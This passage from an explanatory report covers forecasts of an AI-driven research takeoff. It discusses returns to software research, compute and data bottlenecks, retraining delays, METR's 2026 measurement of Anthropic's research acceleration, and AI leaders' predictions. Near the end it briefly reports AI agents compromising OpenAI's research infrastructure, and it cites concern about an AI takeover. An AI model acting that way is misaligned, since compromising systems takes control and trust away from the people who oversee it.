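|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1, so the historical data don't establish whether full automation would make progress accelerate or slow down.

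The biggest doubt concerns computing power, which grew rapidly throughout the period, because some software improvements only help at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale produced a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If only that remainder counted, r would be about 0.1, and the loop would die out. That is an extreme reading, since a company that automates its research would keep its large computers, but much of the estimate could still depend on ever bigger computers.

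Other errors probably make the estimates too low. Most estimates measure the first, general stage of training and leave out later training and better use of tools. They also count a more capable AI as extra researchers, though a crowd of mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can. The measure of labour could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, so their result depends on where they drew each field's boundary.

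Economists have mostly tested this growth law on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

### Six years of progress at three speeds

Suppose two milestones are six years apart at the present pace of progress, and the first arrives in January 2029. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the distance between any two of the milestones.

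| Pace after the first milestone | Time to the second | Date of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 6 years | January 2035 |
| Doubles every year | 2.4 years | May 2031 |
| Grows exponentially, to tenfold after 1.5 years | 1.5 years | July 2030 |

If the pace is multiplied by m each year, the progress after T years is (m^T − 1) ÷ ln m. If the pace doubles yearly, progress reaches six at T = 2.4. The last row uses smooth exponential growth. Under Chan and colleagues' growth law, the pace rises more slowly at first and more steeply later, but the total is about the same.

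The assumption about pace moves the second date by four and a half years, even when forecasters agree on how capable AI is now and how far it has to go. It also changes how much the distance matters. If the milestones are ten years of progress apart instead of six, the second arrives four years later at a constant pace, but only about four months later on the steepest path. This partly explains why people who expect a fast takeoff tend to worry less about definitions. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a year or two, the exact position of each milestone hardly affects the dates.

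### Computing power for experiments

A company with 20 million AI researchers and no new chips would have far less computing power for each researcher's experiments than it has now.

Chan and colleagues argue that labour must matter a great deal, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their researchers. This is a good reason to think labour matters, but a weaker one to think that having ten times as many researchers would speed up progress as much as having a tenth would slow it. Similarly, a restaurant that lost most of its cooks could barely serve dinner, but it couldn't serve ten times as many dinners by hiring ten times as many cooks to share the same stoves.

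The best evidence, a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is mixed. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how well one can replace the other. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power, while above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of it. The estimates cover almost that whole range, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If experiments do have to grow, Chan and colleagues read the data as ruling out an explosion from software alone. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion.

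By a rough calculation, this could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation. If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, as in Greenblatt's rule, and both inputs grew equally fast in the historical data, then labour accounts for only 55% of the progress that the estimates of r attribute to it. With the supply of chips fixed, an r of 1.39 would then fall to 0.76, and progress would slow down.

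There are decent replies to the objection about experiment compute. Researchers can already predict how a large model will perform from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. Some improvements need no experiments. AI with excellent research taste would also waste fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project's model includes this effect, with a typical estimate that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste will improve, because of early results from an unpublished test. None of this has been tried with a fixed stock of chips and an automated workforce, so experiment compute seems the most serious unanswered objection to a very fast takeoff.

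### Data

AI companies are also running short of text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Models can learn to do AI research without more of this data by training on problems with checkable answers, but this helps less in fields like biology, where checking is slow.

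*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) goes further and argues that even unlimited computing power might not make present kinds of AI good at work that can't be graded automatically. The loop could therefore run to its end and produce extremely efficient software that still isn't better than people at everything. A takeoff model that treats A as one number can't represent that outcome. It would give early dates for both a superhuman AI researcher and AI that outdoes all scientists, though only the first date might be right.

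### Weak links

Some research tasks may resist automation for years. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In their model every task is essential, and a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In a simple case with two tasks, total output is

1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each. If both are 1, output is one half. If AI makes Y₁ infinite, output rises only to 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that do matrix calculations at lightning speed while people still have to decide which calculation to do.

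People can speed up research further by moving to the tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli derives the maximum speed-up when they do this and AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research can speed up by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
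|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

The first row uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development that AI completed in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. At that share, even unlimited AI labour would at most roughly double the pace of research. At 90%, the limit could be ten or several hundred times the current pace, depending on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

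Weak links can delay a growth explosion by decades, because it comes only when the last of them have gone. When Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to the history of American business, economic growth rises slowly and reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If automation instead makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until about 2060. These dates concern national income, so they are not forecasts of when AI will outdo scientists. Jones and Tonetti also warn in their 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

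In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much earlier date from a related model. Their model connects several fields of research, so that progress in one makes the others more productive, and lets a richer economy fund more research. In their simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and a mathematical singularity follows within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

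The two papers are closer than their dates suggest, and disagree mainly about how fast automation spreads. Both allow for weak links, and in both, automation that spreads fast enough leads to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti base their speeds on the past, which is sensible for lorries and hospitals but probably too cautious for AI research, where Anthropic's figure rose from about 1% in March to 26%. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, so their six years begin after the weak links in software have gone. A forecaster who uses that figure still has to add the time it takes to reach full automation.

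### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The simple growth law implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli illustrates why this is a problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the law, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe however large the number.

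Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. For a self-sustaining acceleration, both must improve fast enough:

- If only efficiency improves, a company gets ever more AI labour for tasks it has already automated, and then waits for people to do the rest.
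- If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them.

Each kind of progress has its own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one. The central estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above. For capability it is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond the horizon. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining research work. This seems optimistic, given how much less AI achieves on companies' real research than on METR's tidy tasks. But the capability figure could fall by two thirds and still be above 1, whereas a 7% drop would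 take the efficiency figure below 1.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. Because those ranges describe how much the published estimates disagree, Tadepalli says the result should not be read as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute, and if AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model represents that only as higher efficiency.

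Efficiency growth is the input that matters most. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of the runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but it accelerated in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten, and the most relevant one relies on the prices of a few open models. AI companies know much better how quickly their own models are getting cheaper to run, so they could probably reduce the uncertainty by publishing a few numbers.

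### How long each trip round the loop takes

The growth law treats feedback as continuous, as if each discovery instantly made every AI researcher a little better. But many discoveries help only after the company has trained a new model, which can take months. Ord calls the length of one feedback cycle the generation time, and argues that most takeoff models have neglected it.

Suppose the quality of AI starts at 1, and research would raise it each month by a twelfth of its square, a rule chosen to make growth explosive. The table compares improvements that take effect at once with improvements that wait for the next model, released every three months.

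| Month | Quality with instant improvements | Quality with a new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 12 | Infinite | 3.7 |
| 24 | | About 3,200 |

The delay hardly matters at first, but by the end of the year quality has reached only 3.7 instead of infinity. There is still an explosion in the ordinary sense, since quality rises nearly a thousandfold in the second year.

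Ord proves more generally that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if each trip round the loop gets shorter, and quickly enough that infinitely many trips fit into that time. A two-year trip followed by trips of one year, six months, three months and so on would fit into four years. If trips have a minimum length, however short, growth can be faster than exponential but never infinite.

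Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for these loops. Some take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own work, but they soon stop yielding improvements unless the model itself changes. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord therefore expects the pace to climb while AI shortens the loops, hold steady at a much higher level, and then fall as the technology approaches its limits.

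The dates depend heavily on how high that level is. In the six-year illustration, the steepest path reaches the second milestone in 1.5 years, but getting there takes 2.3 years if the pace stops rising at three times the present one.

The main reply is that companies don't have to train a new model from scratch for each improvement. They can improve a finished model with further training or better tools, and more efficient methods shorten training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far this can go.

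The forecasting company FutureSearch co-wrote the timeline forecast for AI 2027 but expected the steps after the superhuman coder to come much later than in the scenario. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), it treated experiments that take weeks, months or years as a significant bottleneck. It may have underestimated how much AI research people can do with short experiments, but it was right that the scenario gave too little weight to the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

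### Retraining in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project made a similar correction to its model in August 2026. Until then, software improvements in the model took effect as soon as they were discovered. The new version simulates the leading company's training run, so an improvement takes effect only after the company has trained an AI system with it. Very fast takeoffs became less likely, because they had depended on many rounds of improvement within a few weeks. Takeoffs that last several years hardly change, because they leave plenty of time for retraining.

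The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips, which could keep a takeoff going after software progress had slowed, so Lifland expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the one in the model. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with him, limits the time from automated coder to TED-AI in each simulated future to two, five or ten years, or sets no limit, with equal chances of each. He also gives each simulation a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, in case research has slow steps that nobody has thought of.

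Nobody had listed the missing retraining time among their doubts about the model, and the group says there may be similar omissions. Most of these are probably delays, because work at a real company involves many more steps than the equations include. This is a reason to distrust the shortest takeoffs especially.

### How a gradual speed-up brings the first milestone forward

A slower takeoff can bring the first milestone closer, because if AI speeds up research gradually, some of the acceleration happens before that milestone.

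Suppose two forecasters agree in December 2026 that, at the current pace of progress, an AI able to do all AI research is five years away and superintelligence another six years after that. The first expects AI to make no further difference to the pace until it can do all the research, after which the pace will rise tenfold in a year and a half. The second expects the pace to rise by 30% every year from December 2026.

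| | Sudden speed-up | Gradual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | December 2031 | February 2030 |
| Superintelligence | June 2033 | February 2032 |
| Time between them | 1.5 years | 2 years |

The gradual path has the slower takeoff but reaches both milestones more than a year earlier. For predicting when AI will outdo AI researchers, the speed-up before that milestone matters more than the explosion after it. The speed-up is also easier to check, and METR tried to measure it at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

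Modellers can also count an early speed-up from AI twice. The AI Futures Project used to assume that people alone had produced the current pace of progress. As AI contributed more, that assumption became false, and the model included AI's contribution both in the trend it extended and in the help from AI it added afterwards. The group corrected the mistake in August. It would otherwise have made the forecast date for an automated coder too early.

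## How one measurement moved forecasts in November 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, forecasters mostly had to guess how much AI was already speeding up AI research. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them an outside estimate for one company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027, but others who read the assessment hardly changed their minds.

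### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

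Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. It worked from the company's records and what employees said.

### From 15 points a year to 29

The public part of METR's case depends mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the underlying figures. Until October 2025, Anthropic's score rose by 15 points a year. After that it rose by 29 points a year, about 1.9 times as fast.

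| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

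The older pace may be the less reliable of the two being compared. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, and if its normal pace was 20 points a year, the same 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.45. METR gives two possible explanations for why the speed-up is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case the 1.9 for Anthropic alone is probably an overestimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, and then 1.4 may be an underestimate.

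Including the unreleased models makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and kept its old rate before and after. Someone who saw only the public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR dated each unreleased model to the day most Anthropic employees could first use it.

The forecast date for any milestone depends on whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly. Suppose a milestone is 29 points away. If the new pace lasts, Anthropic will reach it in a year, but if there was a single jump and the pace has gone back to 15 points a year, it will need almost two.

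All of these figures describe tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. A SAR also needs research taste, and METR considers the link between the index and broader ability uncertain.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change.

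The staff did not agree on an answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly the developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed.

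Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration METR measured came mainly from people working with AI, and the loop in which AI improves itself unaided had not begun.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

METR had doubted Anthropic's account of automated research before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the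 possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

By August, this possibility was the main issue. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

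No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Cotra judges from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

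Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

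METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered, so there is little reason to doubt that the redacted evidence exists. But METR's judgement of "about twice", on which its own team was not unanimous, relies partly on that evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the same evidence would have led them to 1.3 or 3 instead.

### From "twice as fast" to a factor of 1.7

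Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They needed to isolate AI's contribution because that is the part of the speedup that could feed back into still faster research.

Simple ways of calculating 80% of a doubling all give about this answer. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If the causes multiply, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Replacing 2 with the measured 1.9 in that formula gives 1.67. The table uses the multiplicative method for other inputs.

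| Overall speed-up | AI's factor if it caused 80% | AI's factor if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up factor of 1.3 or 3, and its 80% figure is a guess. So 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, with a very wide range around it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that 1.7 puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

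### Dates for a superhuman AI researcher

They then estimated when a SAR would arrive by several methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
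| Tom Davidson's simple model of takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration. It gives July if every input is set to its central value and September if the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

The second extends Anthropic's figures for automation, which rose from about 1% in March to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027, which fits "late 2027". Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of the year. The last tasks will probably be the hardest to automate, though, so a straight line looks optimistic.

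The mid-2028 date comes from extending an exponential trend in staff's estimates of their own productivity, much like the uplift formula for automated coders. Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than exponential, but that staff may overestimate their productivity. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, but whether they can is disputed.

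The group got its earliest date by running its full model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those futures was February 2027. This is earlier than the date from the simple trend in taste, partly because automation speeds up later progress in the full model, and partly because AI already had better taste in the futures the group kept. In the median one of these futures, its taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026.

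The group also tried requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates became later because AI's contribution was growing even faster than that in most futures the November filter had kept. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already very fast, since the gain above 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

All the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

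### A result the model gave less than 4%

The filter kept only futures that had looked unlikely in August. At that time, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was under 4% in the version of the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, and even lower in the other versions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had just reported that their timelines had barely changed and that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

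When somebody reports a result that a model gave 4%, the report may be wrong as well as the model. Suppose METR would find such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then give the speed-up a probability of only

(0.04 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 27%.

Filtering the model skips this step and treats 1.7 as a fact. METR's estimate does deserve more trust than the model, whose creators already adjusted its results by hand. But the surprise should probably also have lowered confidence in the 1.7 somewhat, and the February date doesn't account for that.

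Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model's inputs and structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and could not reach a strong conclusion, but they inferred that uplift must recently have been rising by a larger factor with each extra point on the capabilities index.

Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a much smaller speedup than 1.7. A coding uplift of 2, with the gain doubling every five months, would have reached about 2.5 by November. If coding is half of research, that makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive and, by Greenblatt's rule, overall progress 1.3 times as fast. To reach 1.7 by the same steps, the coding uplift would have to be almost 7. So either AI was helping coders far more than Kokotajlo had assumed, or it was also helping a lot with the rest of research, or METR's estimate is too high.

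### Ten times the labour, or more computing power

Cotra works in the other direction, from the doubled pace back to what it implies about researchers:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If the first keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress can double only if algorithms improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
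2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments follows its old trend, researchers must become more productive by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months at the higher pace researchers need a still larger boost. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

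A factor of 10 is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. Cotra compares it to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If faster research leads to further acceleration, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about computing power in the second step. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from the computing power researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra experiments lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

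Under Greenblatt's rule, the productivity gain needed to double the pace of software progress depends heavily on computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays on its old trend, researchers must be 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as productive. If it rises in step with their productivity, they need only be twice as productive, and the extra labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. If AI and the added computing power together explain only 80% of the acceleration, as METR's guess allows, labour's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%.

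AI arguably caused the whole effect, since Anthropic wouldn't have wanted the extra computing power without it, but a forecast still needs to separate AI labour from computing power. AI labour can multiply as fast as the software improves, whereas somebody has to buy or free up chips, and a company that has already moved most of its chips to research can't do so again. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is real but will be harder to sustain.

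### What other forecasters concluded

Paul Christiano, who proposed the test of takeoff speed based on world output, took the most alarming view. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. This warning about risk doesn't give a median date to compare with the AI Futures Project's.

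The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. This is compatible with the forecast of a SAR in 2027, despite the later date, because the milestones differ. If a SAR arrived at the end of 2027 and takeoff lasted two years, both forecasts would be right.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the same milestone. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also notes that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

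He also complains that the measurement should not have surprised people so much. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who believed that estimate would have learned little from METR. This is a decent argument, but outsiders had reasonable grounds to discount a company's estimate of its own progress, and METR's access to internal data removed some of those grounds.

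Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite its limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the early dates, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how hard METR looked for them or what it counted as a bottleneck.

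Besides Tadepalli's argument, the clearest sceptical evidence is the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal time horizon. His finding concerns a different company and a different measure, so it doesn't refute METR's result. But if progress had generally doubled at the leading companies, one would expect to see it in OpenAI's figures too.

### What the measurement moved, and what the takeoff model added

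Suppose that in November 2026 a SAR was four years of progress away at the old pace. Nobody knows the true distance.

| Pace from November 2026 | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| The old pace | November 2030 |
| Constant at 1.4 times the old pace | September 2029 |
| Constant at twice the old pace | November 2028 |
| Twice the old pace, then doubling every year | February 2028 |

METR's central estimate brings the date forward by two years, even if the pace never rises again. Assuming the pace keeps doubling brings the date forward by another nine months. The choice between 1.4 and 2, both from METR's assessment, changes the date about as much as that assumption does.

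The AI Futures Project's results have a similar pattern. Extending its trend in research taste without further acceleration gives a date of July or September 2027, while its filtered model gives February 2027. Some of that five-to-seven-month difference comes from the model's higher estimate of AI's present taste. The group changed its mind mostly because it accepted METR's estimate of the pace.

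The simple trend still depends partly on the model, though. METR's index has no set score at which an AI becomes a SAR, so someone has to decide how much taste a SAR needs, and the group used the filtered model to help choose plausible values for the simple trend. If the required level is set too low, both dates are too early, however fast AI improves. People who expect AGI around 2050, as LEAP's median expert did in the spring, may well accept METR's measurement and still think the remaining progress will take far more than four years.

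Anthropic could settle parts of this dispute with data it already has. Tadepalli's explanation could be tested against the computing power Anthropic used for experiments in each quarter since 2024. If that rose well above its earlier trend as progress sped up, AI labour contributed less than METR guessed. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would test Cotra's first step, which implies that algorithms were improving at least twice as fast as before. Scores for the next few internal models would help to distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump.

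Nobody yet has the data to test the takeoff model, because it is about what happens next. AI's factor will be about 3.5 by May 2027 if it keeps growing as it does in the group's figures for May and November, but still near 1.7 if it has levelled off. A second assessment with the same access should show which has happened.

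## What company leaders predict, and in which words

METR's assessment gave outsiders a brief look at evidence that Anthropic's managers see every day. Leaders of AI companies have long made predictions about research with access to such internal evidence, and several of those predictions reached their target dates in 2026. Most of the predictions give dates between 2026 and 2029, but they refer to very different systems and so don't form a single forecast.

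| Who | When they said it | What will exist | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI "research intern" | September 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024 and 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor with no people involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
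| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 |

Suppose that at the end of 2028 a company has an AI system that can design, train and test its own successor, but is poor at biology and has never produced a new physical theory. The event Clark considers likely would have happened. The system would not yet be AGI by Hassabis's standard, and it would fall short of Amodei's "country of geniuses" in biology.

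### OpenAI's intern

According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman originally said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. "Plausible" could mean a chance of 20% or 80%. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* called the 2028 system "fully automated", but OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. That is a lower target than a superhuman AI researcher, which has to work alone.

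On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself chose the goal, judged whether it had been met, and announced the success.

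Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that the figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

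There is less evidence about how well the agents perform. Their success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced, and people set the priorities and judged the results. The claim seems fair if an intern is someone who gets a lot done with frequent help. But the intervention figure is for tasks of up to eight hours, and the definition includes tasks of several days.

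The March 2028 goal also depends on OpenAI's decisions about safety. In July, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Restrictions on one model may therefore delay a company's research less than expected.

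### Amodei's geniuses and Clark's engineers

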